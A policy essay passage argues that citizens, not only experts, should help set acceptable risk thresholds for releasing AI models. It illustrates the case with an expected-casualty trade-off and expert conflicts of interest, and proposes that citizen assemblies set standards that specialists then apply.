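The case for involving citizens is that expertise can't settle how much danger is worth accepting. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Another year of testing would remove that risk but delay medical advances that would have saved 15 lives. Releasing the model now would cause 10 deaths on average, so it would save more lives on average than waiting.

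Someone could fully understand these figures and still prefer to wait. She might give extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe, or object that the people who would die in the accident never agreed to the risk. An engineer knows more than she does about how likely the accident is, but has no special authority on whether the trade-off is fair.

In practice, the estimate will be much less certain. If experts put the chance of an accident between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected number of deaths ranges from 1 to 100. Choosing which estimate to act on partly means judging which mistake would be worse, so experts can't supply the facts and leave all the value judgements to others.

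Experts may also have interests or priorities that the public doesn't share. Aaronson and Moreno note that governments tend to consult academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI and often have a direct interest in how the government regulates it. An expert agency would also recruit mostly from highly educated professionals, who showed a weaker preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

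Citizens can't review every model, because even a four-day assembly takes months to organise. They could instead help set a general standard in advance, such as how small the chance of a mass-casualty accident must be before a company may release a model. They would need honest estimates, and companies are withholding some of the best evidence.

Specialists would then judge whether a particular model met the standard. METR already does something similar when it assesses whether Anthropic's models have crossed a warning threshold. But Anthropic chose that threshold itself, and neither Congress nor voters had a say in it.
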